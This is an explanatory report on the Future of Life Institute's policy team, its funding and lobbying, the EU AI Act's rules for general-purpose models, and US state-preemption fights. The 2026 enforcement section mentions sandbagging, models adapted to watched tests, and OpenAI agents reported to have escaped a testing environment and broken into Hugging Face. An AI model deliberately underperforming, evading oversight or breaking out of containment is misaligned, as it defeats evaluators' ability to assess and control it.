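# The Future of Life Institute's policy team in Brussels, Washington and the UN

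## The team, its members and its funding

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They still make up its board. FLI is best known for an open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories.

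The policy team tries to address these worries through law. It works mainly from Washington, California, Brussels, New York and Geneva, according to FLI's *Policy and Research*. In the United States it promotes AI bills in Congress and in the states. In Europe it wants strong enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. At the UN it calls for a new agency to govern AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

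### Who does what

The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed 40 staff in November 2026, 23 of them under policy, including two fellows. Mark Brakel runs the policy team as global director of policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel*, he came from the Dutch diplomatic service, which had posted him to its embassy in Iraq, and ran FLI's European work before taking over the whole team.

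Risto Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He previously researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission and worked at the World Economic Forum on what a good economic future with AI might look like. He also runs a newsletter on the AI Act with more than 50,000 subscribers and is a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium. He sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board, according to FLI's *Risto Uuk*, so he advises an EU government while he advocates for FLI's positions in Brussels.

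Michael Kleinman, head of US policy, was on Meta's AI policy team and, before that, directed Amnesty International USA's work on technology and human rights. Earlier still, he was an aid worker in Afghanistan, Sudan and Iraq, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman*. Jason Van Beek, chief government affairs officer, was previously general counsel to John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, according to the institute's *Jason Van Beek*.

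Hamza Chaudhry leads FLI's work on AI and national security from Washington. Much of this work concerns what FLI calls AI convergence, the way AI can increase nuclear, biological and cyber threats. He also covers the use of AI in military systems, including nuclear command, and the security of the computing hardware behind AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Hamza Chaudhry*, his job combines dealing with federal officials and making grants. He has degrees from the London School of Economics and Harvard's Kennedy School.

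Anna Hehir heads the work on military AI, Ann Deer leads engagement with the UN, and Dalia Hashad is in charge of state affairs in the United States. Other colleagues cover Britain, South Korea and the Middle East, and one builds coalitions with organised labour.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher, has left. He worked with Uuk on how to define general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many distinct tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* now describes him in the past tense and credits him with a database of more than 600 "soft law" programmes, meaning AI rules that courts can't enforce.

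### From two people in Europe to 23

FLI began its EU work in 2021 by hiring Brakel and Uuk. They were still the entire EU team in January 2022, when they invited questions on an online forum and advertised for a third colleague. They said their two priorities for Europe were reducing the existential risk from increasingly powerful AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. They had already approached the governments of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries, but acknowledged that such a small team could not cover many capitals.

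The American side was also thinly staffed. Jared Brown covered both US and international policy in a single post. He had been an analyst of emergency management and homeland security at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, according to *Jared Brown* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. When FLI advertised for a US director in 2022, it wanted someone to start with California's legislature and hire one more representative. Landon Klein, a later US director, had worked in that legislature, advising the State Assembly's privacy committee on bills about data, surveillance and AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Landon Klein*. Several people now do the work of those directors. Kleinman oversees US policy as a whole, and there are separate senior posts for government affairs, the states and national security.

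### Where the money comes from

A 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made this growth possible. FLI calls it a major unconditional contribution, and part of it serves as an endowment, a reserve on which FLI draws to pay for its work. With it, FLI's revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, according to the tax-return totals in *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* by InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles non-profits. Elon Musk had paid for FLI's first grant programme in AI safety soon after its founding, and FLI reports more than 1,800 donations since then, but FLI's *Finances* names Buterin as its largest donor "by far".

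Ordinary fundraising covers very little of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) spending. An earlier edition of its *Finances* reported $85,000 in income from individual and new donors in 2024, against spending of about $17 million. FLI again reports limited fundraising for 2025, with the endowment covering the gap.

FLI declared gifts of about €38.5 million for 2025 in its entry in the German parliament's public lobbying register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Nearly all of this money was an unrestricted donation from the Lightcone Foundation. The entry does not connect the foundation with Buterin, and FLI does not mention it in its own account of its finances. One very large gift is consistent with doing little fundraising, but anyone who read only FLI's account would think it lived off its savings in 2025.

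Spending nearly tripled between the two years, and grants to other organisations account for most of the increase. The table's dollar amounts for 2024 are calculated from FLI's rounded, unaudited percentages.

| Category | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | about $8.3m (49%) | $26.7m (58%) |
| Contract and professional fees | about $2.2m (13%) | $6.5m (14%) |
| Media and outreach | about $1.9m (11%) | $5.8m (13%) |
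| Personnel | about $3.4m (20%) | $5.0m (11%) |
| Events and travel | about $0.9m (5%) | $1.7m (4%) |
| Office and other | about $0.3m (2%) | $0.5m (1%) |
| Total | about $17m | $46.2m |

### Lobbying, public education and grants

That table has no line for "lobbying", which the law defines much more narrowly than influence. For a US charity, lobbying means trying to affect particular legislation. If Van Beek asks a senator's office to oppose a bill, that is lobbying. Public education informs people without pressing for a vote. FLI's website on the AI Act, described in the Future of Life Institute's *About us*, offers news and analysis of the law and is mostly public education. Grant-making means paying others to do research or outreach.

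FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such charities may lobby within limits but may not take part in election campaigns, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. The default limit is vaguely defined and says only that lobbying must not form a substantial part of what the charity does. A charity can instead choose a numerical limit, which the IRS sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance begins at 20 per cent of spending for small charities. Above $1.5 million of spending, it is $225,000 plus 5 per cent of the excess, up to a cap of $1 million, which it reaches at $17 million of spending. A charity that exceeds its allowance in one year pays a tax of 25 per cent on the excess, and one that lobbies too much over four years can lose its tax exemption.

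If FLI has chosen this test, it could have spent up to $1 million on lobbying in 2025, about 2 per cent of its total spending. No more than a quarter of that allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, in which a group urges the public to press legislators, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). The Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021) describes an exception for research, which does not count towards the limit if it gives a full and fair account of the facts and the group makes it public. A charity can therefore lawfully spend heavily on shaping a debate while reporting very little lobbying.

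FLI's declared spending on lobbying in the United States is modest. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total from federal filings, all made through the law firm Dentons US, at about $450,000 through March 2026. Federal filings do not cover lobbying of state legislatures, where FLI is also active.

The EU relies on disclosure instead of a limit on lobbying. Its Transparency Register lists over 17,000 organisations and is meant to show who seeks to influence EU decisions, for which interests and with what resources (Kergueno, *Who really has the EU's ear*, 2026). Non-commercial bodies have not had to give a lobbying budget since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' page on another non-profit, *The Future Society* (2024). FLI still declared €446,619 for 2024, which covers salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. It also declared six lobbyists, whose time added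 up to 3.25 full-time posts. These figures are from the register, as cited in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

In Germany FLI declared €0 and 0.00 full-time posts for 2025. In the same entry it named Brakel, Hehir and Tegmark as its lobbyists, described occasional events and direct meetings with members of the Bundestag, and asked Germany to open negotiations on a weapons treaty. FLI did lobby there, so the zeros presumably mean that it assigns almost no cost to Germany.

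### The charge that donors set the agenda

Critics say that wealthy donors pay groups like FLI to keep lawmakers focused on extreme future risks instead of harms already under way. The 2023 letter provoked much of this criticism. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter put forward priorities that suit FLI's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI at the time.

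FLI had cited a paper that Mitchell wrote with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four replied with a joint statement. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces a passage in which they called FLI a longtermist organisation, one that gives great moral weight to the far future. They said the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems today. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that regulation should promote transparency and accountability and curb exploitative labour practices.

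The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed with FLI that misinformation, effects on work and safety are among the main risks of AI. But in a post quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, they wrote that the letter addressed a speculative version of each risk and left out the version already hurting people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another computer scientist, told Tech Policy Press that he would have welcomed a pause that acknowledged existing harms and the safeguards others had already proposed.

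The best-known reporting on donors concerns Open Philanthropy, not FLI. Fortune (2023) relayed a Politico investigation of Open Philanthropy, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics cited there feared that Congress would neglect more immediate rules for technology firms. The reporting is evidence of how a donor can gain a hearing in Washington, but not of how FLI operates, since FLI sends its own staff under its own name. Opponents of regulation have since criticised donor influence for the opposite purpose. A report by the Bull Moose Project lists FLI among the groups funded by a network of "doomer" donors, and the head of the advocacy group Build American AI warns that such spending will make America fall behind. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes both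 from the New York Post, calls the newspaper's account deceptive.

FLI argues that AI's present and future harms both need attention. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as serious harms, and cites FLI's support for the AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. Later that year FLI and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on present harms and emerging threats. In 2026 FLI produced a paper titled *AI Child Safety Act* and an agreement with Florida's state agencies on harm from companion chatbots. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk, who has donated to FLI, had no part in drafting the pause letter. FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any AI company, including Musk's, and states that Buterin, another donor, has no role in its decisions. The exception is Tallinn, a past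 donor who votes on the board and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors.

Buterin gave once and without conditions, so he has little means of dictating FLI's position in 2026, which answers the cruder accusation. But his money let people who already held certain priorities hire 23 staff, while groups with other priorities might afford two. FLI's safeguards against interference don't remove that advantage. It is harder to say whether the advantage has drawn lawmakers' attention away from present harms. The critics quoted here argue that it has but don't measure the effect, and FLI's recent work on children and chatbots is some evidence against them.

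### When a law resembles a proposal

FLI and its critics both assume that the team changes what governments do. FLI credits Uuk with helping to shape the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. A Politico report, which NEWS.am summarised, said FLI influenced some of the Act's most disputed elements, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Similarity between a group's proposal and the final law is weak evidence of influence, though the assumption may well be right.

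A law may match a group's request because other groups asked for the same thing, because lawmakers already intended it, or because a public event influenced everyone at once, as the release of ChatGPT did in late 2022. Experienced advocates can also shape their requests to fit what a parliament looks ready to pass. A group that makes thirty recommendations will probably find a few of them in any law, and it lists those few in its annual report.

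FLI wrote in its FAQ in 2023 that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the pause letter to urge governments to move faster on its principles for AI ethics. UNESCO's members had adopted those principles in November 2021, sixteen months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused them. It may have led some governments to act on them sooner, but showing that would require evidence, such as a government that acted earlier than it had planned.

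A claim of influence is credible when the group made its request before officials acted and the law contains some detail peculiar to that request, such as an unusual definition or threshold. Records of meetings or testimony show that the group had the opportunity to influence the law. Someone must also explain what would have happened without the group, and a staff biography is the least useful source for this. An official who drafted the text is a better source, and so is a defeated opponent, though losing lobbyists sometimes exaggerate the strength of whoever beat them.

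## General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by intended purpose and attached duties to the riskier purposes. Software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements that a spam filter would not. This scheme was poorly suited to systems with no particular purpose. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, can screen applicants, write spam or translate a recipe, whether or not OpenAI intended those uses. Under the draft, GPT-3 itself had no risk category, and a company that built a hiring tool on it would have had to make the whole product comply.

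FLI and other respondents pointed out this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). That November, Slovenia was chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It added a first article on general-purpose systems, which left their developers largely exempt.

### FLI's argument in 2022

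In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that the AI Act should cover developers of general-purpose AI. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) begins by pointing out that one model can underlie hundreds of products, so a single flaw can reach all of them. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system. If its developer didn't correct the bias, it could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots.

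The opposing argument is that the risk lies in how a system is used. A biased model could do far more harm ranking asylum claims than writing limericks, and only the organisation using it knows which it is doing. The Commission's draft rested on this reasoning, and FLI accepted part of it. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) left human oversight and testing for particular uses to the companies that deploy a system. But those companies did not choose the training data or the design, so they can't be expected to repair a bias that comes from either. That seems right for flaws that arise in training, but it is less convincing for harm that depends mainly on what a customer decides to do.

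FLI's second premise was that developers are best placed to find and fix flaws. FLI also wrote that these systems surprise their own developers, citing GPT-3, which unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. The two claims are compatible if the first means only that developers know more than their customers do, not that they can foresee everything.

Open-source models are a harder case because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Brakel and Uuk wanted developers to check how customers were using a system throughout its life and to cut off those who created risks. Developers can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. Brakel and Uuk's definition expressly included open-source software, but they did not explain how its developers would carry out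 the checks. Their proposal for an outside assessment before release fits open models better, because the developer still has control of the model then.

The third premise, which FLI credited to the responsible AI organisation ALLAI, was that exempting developers would put the whole burden of compliance on the downstream firms that build on their models. A start-up might be unable to afford compliance or might find it technically impossible. FLI added that the developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies, so regulating them would relieve European businesses.

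This was harder to say by 2023, when the French company Mistral had begun building its own models and critics could argue that the rules would hold back Europe's few contenders. Brakel and Uuk replied that computing power, data and talent would decide Europe's position. London, outside the EU, had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined, and OpenAI alone had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. They also pointed to commercial aviation, which is heavily regulated, and where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. These figures are good evidence that Europe had bigger handicaps than regulation, but they don't show that regulation is cheap, and a fixed compliance cost burdens the smallest developers most.

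### Defining a system without a purpose

FLI's first definition, in May 2022, borrowed the Council's phrase "generally applicable functions", with examples such as image recognition and translation. Five months later, its own researchers rejected that wording in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre, Uuk and colleagues, 2022) because they thought it covered many products with a fixed purpose. They proposed defining a general-purpose system as one that can do, or be adapted to do, a variety of "distinct tasks", among them some that its developers did not deliberately train it to do.

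The last condition is mainly what separates general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones. Developers choose a fixed-purpose system's tasks and then train it to do them, whereas people choose tasks for a general-purpose system after it has been trained. The distinction doesn't depend on how capable the system is. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, but it is a narrow system.

The definition still depends on what counts as a distinct task, and vagueness has a price. In a survey of European start-ups, 45 per cent said that their products were general-purpose under the Council's draft and another 13 per cent weren't sure. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, who cite the survey, compared four possible tests:

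- **Quantity** counts the tasks that a system can do, using an official list. Someone has to keep the list up to date and decide, for example, whether "recommending" and "advising on" an economic policy are one task or two.
- **Performance** asks how well the system does them. A crude autocomplete program could in theory write a report, but a very bad one. Regulators would need to choose benchmarks, and developers might misrepresent their results.
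- **Adaptability** asks how easily the system takes on new tasks, for instance from a few examples. The makers of the game AI Dungeon set up GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found prompts that gave them the rest of its abilities.
- **Emergence** asks whether new abilities appear as a system grows. They are a good sign of generality, but a regulator can't always predict them, and their absence proves little.

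The three suggested that passing an agreed threshold on any one of the four tests should be enough, though they preferred to consider them together. They did not set the thresholds, so the verdicts below are rough. FLI listed MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as general-purpose in 2022.

| Test | Facial recognition system | GPT-3 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One task | Many, including translation, summaries and coding | About 60 games in all, but one for each trained copy |
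| Performance | Can be high on its one task | Uneven | Very high at Go, chess and shogi |
| Adaptability | Needs retraining | Learns some tasks from a few examples in the prompt | Needs training again for each game |
| Emergence | None expected | Wrote simple programs unexpectedly | None outside the game it trained on |
| Verdict | Fixed-purpose | General-purpose | Disputed |

DeepMind trained a separate copy of MuZero for each game. The learning method is general, but a copy trained on chess can only play chess, so it fails the definition FLI's researchers proposed. MuZero passes the quantity test if a regulator counts the games across all the copies. The regulator can't use the four tests to decide whether MuZero qualifies, because the answer depends on whether the "system" is the method or the trained copy.

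Lawmakers avoided some of this by regulating models, meaning the trained copies. Article 3(63) of the final Act covers a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other products. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that the definition applies however the developer releases the model, with an exception for research and prototyping before release. The definition considers both how many tasks a model can do and how well it does them, and drops the condition about tasks for which nobody trained the model.

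For the strictest duties, lawmakers added a measure outside the four tests, the amount of computation used in training. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. GPT-3 would therefore count as general-purpose but would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. MuZero, which generates no language, images or video, would not meet the guideline.

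A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, and it can't lower the figure by making its model deliberately underperform on tests, as Uuk and colleagues feared could happen with task counts and benchmarks. But computing power is only a proxy for a model's abilities, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less of it. For that reason, the Commission may also designate models below the threshold, and a developer above it may argue that its model does not belong in the category.

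### From FLI's requests to the final law

By late 2022 the Council had accepted that developers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. In June 2023 Parliament went further and proposed separate rules for foundation models, its term for large models on which others build. Parliament and the Council then had to reconcile their positions in trilogues, the closing talks that also include the Commission. Brakel and Uuk published recommendations for these talks in July. They preferred the Council's single category because two categories with different burdens might tempt developers to keep European firms from building on their models.

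In autumn 2023 the approach nearly failed. France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's position, according to Gstrein and colleagues. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Developers of general-purpose models must now write technical documentation, give firms that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and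 intrusion.

FLI got about half of what it wanted:

| FLI's request in July 2023 | In the final Act? |
|---|---|
| One category that includes foundation models and generative AI | Yes |
| Coverage of open-source models | Yes, with lighter duties for most |
| No exemption for developers who merely forbid high-risk uses | Yes |
| Checks on customers throughout a system's life | No |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | No: developers evaluate their own models, though the Commission can also do so |
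| An independent EU agency for AI | Partly: the AI Office is a department of the Commission |

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal, finds the Act's general-purpose AI sections especially problematic and wants the EU to halt implementation, according to ECIPE's *Should the EU pause its AI Act*. He complains that nobody had time to examine the sections' effects. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) also describe them as late additions that depart from the product-safety design of the rest of the Act.

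FLI raised the problem early enough to have influenced the outcome, but others raised it too. Axel Voss, a German conservative in Parliament, had suggested a version of FLI's 2022 definition in a draft opinion before FLI published its paper. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Distributed AI Research Institute led a policy brief with more than 50 signatories. They also asked the EU to cover general-purpose AI, regulate it from the development stage and stop developers from escaping responsibility with a disclaimer. One of the leaders was Timnit Gebru, who had attacked FLI's pause letter. The rule probably had a good chance without FLI, since people who reject FLI's view of AI risk also asked for it.

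The two groups differed on the details. AI Now's group recommended the Council's definition, which FLI's researchers had called too broad. It also warned that narrow evaluation methods could become a box-ticking exercise, whereas FLI wanted auditors to test models on a range of benchmarks and certify them.

FLI's more distinctive requests, for customer checks and outside certification, failed. The best evidence of FLI's influence is the phrase "distinct tasks", since its researchers had argued for "tasks" over the Council's "functions". But other groups had also proposed definitions based on tasks, and Parliament's 2023 version already had similar wording. FLI most likely helped to put the subject on the agenda in 2021 and 2022 and had a small effect on the wording, while much of the remaining influence came from ChatGPT and a broad coalition.

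### The Code of Practice and the campaign for delay

The Act states the duties in general terms and requires the AI Office to organise the drafting of a Code of Practice that sets out the details. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply. Nearly a thousand stakeholders, including FLI, took part in the drafting. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) complained that developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society had no equivalent. They thought the final text was substantially weaker than earlier drafts.

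The Code was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. A week earlier, the chief executives of 46 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Siemens, had asked for a two-year pause. A group of founders and investors argued that companies can't comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form.

Caroli and Uuk answered that the duties were in the Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024, and that the Code only offered one way to meet them. They argued that the strictest rules would affect a handful of companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks, and that a delay would penalise those that had prepared on time. Their reply answers the demand for a two-year delay better than it answers the complaint about three weeks. But the companies had less to fear from August 2025 than they implied in their letter,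 because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026.

FLI can't take credit for the Commission's refusal to pause the AI Act. A Commission spokesman had ruled out a pause on 4 July, six days before the article appeared, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. More than twenty companies have since signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

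The campaign for delay did succeed with the rules for high-risk uses. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, said in September 2025 that the Code had clarified developers' responsibilities but that the EU should pause the high-risk rules, Euronews (2025) reported. The EU delayed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which Parliament adopted in June 2026. Most high-risk rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises lawmakers for reopening safeguards that had not yet taken effect. By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the EU has only postponed the problem. The rules for general-purpose models, which were absent from the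 Commission's original draft, are now in force before the high-risk rules that were central to it.

### The newsletter and the website

Many people rely on FLI to follow the AI Act. Uuk publishes a newsletter every two weeks, and the website he set up is among the top search results for the Act. It has a browsable copy of the law and a questionnaire that companies can use to find out in about ten minutes which duties apply to them. FLI says its most popular resources reach over 60,000 professionals a week.

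The newsletter mainly summarises other people's articles, but choosing which ones to include is still a form of influence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints that enforcement was slow and short of staff, but included no article arguing that the Act demands too much. Readers can see that FLI publishes the newsletter, though a lawyer just looking up Article 53 may not think much about this.

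### Enforcement in 2026

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), FLI's response, is much more technical than its 2022 paper. Uuk welcomed the Commission's plan to demand access to a model's weights and the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. Testers who only send questions to a model from outside may miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Uuk also supported a power to make developers switch off logging, so that developers can't watch the tests and adapt the model to them.

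Uuk then made seven recommendations. The Commission should:

- set stricter rules on the independence of its outside experts;
- be able to order urgent measures against models already on the market, and at any stage of a case;
- keep the names of complainants confidential, because a firm that depends on a model may fear losing access to it;
- spell out when it can impose penalties that grow until a developer complies;
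- publish summaries of its findings and accept evidence from civil society;
- allow longer evaluations for riskier models;
- test models both with and without their safety measures, since the safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.

Uuk made a concession on independence. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from AI companies if they had cut their current ties, because so few other people know how to do the work. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous year would exclude them. In both periods, they would have to wait a year before joining a developer. The early evaluations, which will set the pattern for later ones, could therefore depend on people who recently worked for the industry, but excluding those people may leave evaluators who lack the expertise to find problems.

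The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office had more than 125 employees in July, but only 36 in its evaluation unit.

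In July OpenAI's agents had already escaped a restricted testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could intervene. FLI's 2022 proposal would not have closed this gap, because it also tied most duties to putting a system on the market. Brakel and Uuk came closer to closing it in 2023, when they asked that developers tell the AI Office about their release plans for systems still in development.

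By October, Voss was complaining that enforcement fell short of what he wanted and that the EU had neglected liability, a company's legal duty to pay for harm it causes. The Commission had earlier withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament, argued for a new European approach in the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), on which Uuk also appeared. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act.

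## Preemption, liability and national security in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Much of its AI law comes from the states, especially California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The Trump administration and many members of Congress want federal law to override, or preempt, some of these state laws. FLI's American team wants to prevent this.

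A federal law can act as a floor, which states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which they may not. For most critical safety incidents, California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a floor, New York could keep its stricter one, but if the deadline were a ceiling, developers in New York would have 12 more days to report.

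Congress can also block state rules without setting a federal rule in their place. In 2025 it considered barring states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, a period negotiators later cut to five. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

### The case for state laws and the case against

FLI's main argument is that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents. A few days later, Kleinman wrote in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) that states would have "no choice but to continue filling the void" until strong federal standards existed. He cited polling in which more than 70 per cent of voters wanted the government to set safety standards. He also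 compared the law's protections to those for medicines and aircraft. That comparison is too generous, because regulators approve medicines before anyone can sell them, while SB 53 mostly makes developers disclose what they do.

One argument for a ceiling is cost, since a company that sells one model everywhere may have to follow dozens of different laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), members of both parties call for one national standard so that developers know the rules and America stays ahead of its rivals. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House also says states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

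The patchwork of state laws burdens developers of the most advanced models less than these politicians suggest. The California and New York laws and an Illinois bill have nearly the same structure, and a developer meets all three deadlines if it reports incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law match industry practice. Rules like these are unlikely to make America lose its lead over China. The complaint is stronger for chatbots or hiring software, where small firms must comply too and states may require incompatible designs.

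The White House's point about jurisdiction is harder to answer, because a model trained in California is also used in Texas, so Californian legislators can end up setting rules for Texans. Kleinman replies that Congress has left a void, but this justifies state laws only while the void lasts and is not an argument against replacing them with a strong federal law.

### From the White House proposals to the Senate

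Republicans revived the push for preemption in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). An attempt to put it in the annual defence bill failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", while letting states keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights.

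FLI rejected the proposals two days later. In *Statement*, Jones (2026) called the executive order fairly weak without Congress and accused the administration's David Sacks of trying to kill state child-safety bills, most notably in Utah. Kleinman, in the same document, described preemption "without meaningful guardrails" as a handout to Big Tech. The White House had promised to leave child-safety laws alone, but its exemption covered laws "of general applicability", so a state law written only for chatbots might not qualify.

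Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a more serious bargain in June with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not laws on how people use or deploy models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover risks from the developer's own use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

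Most of these duties come from the state laws that the draft would override. The draft adds a requirement that large developers hire licensed outside auditors within a year and again every six months. But development and deployment are hard to separate, as FPF points out. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the federal law might override a state rule that required the company to change how it trains or tests the model before release.

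Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. States would lose little on the day it took effect, because federal law would contain most of what they had already enacted, but they would lose the power to respond to whatever AI developers did in the next three years. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

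The sponsors moved in that direction in July by introducing part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Meanwhile, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The senators had not published a text.

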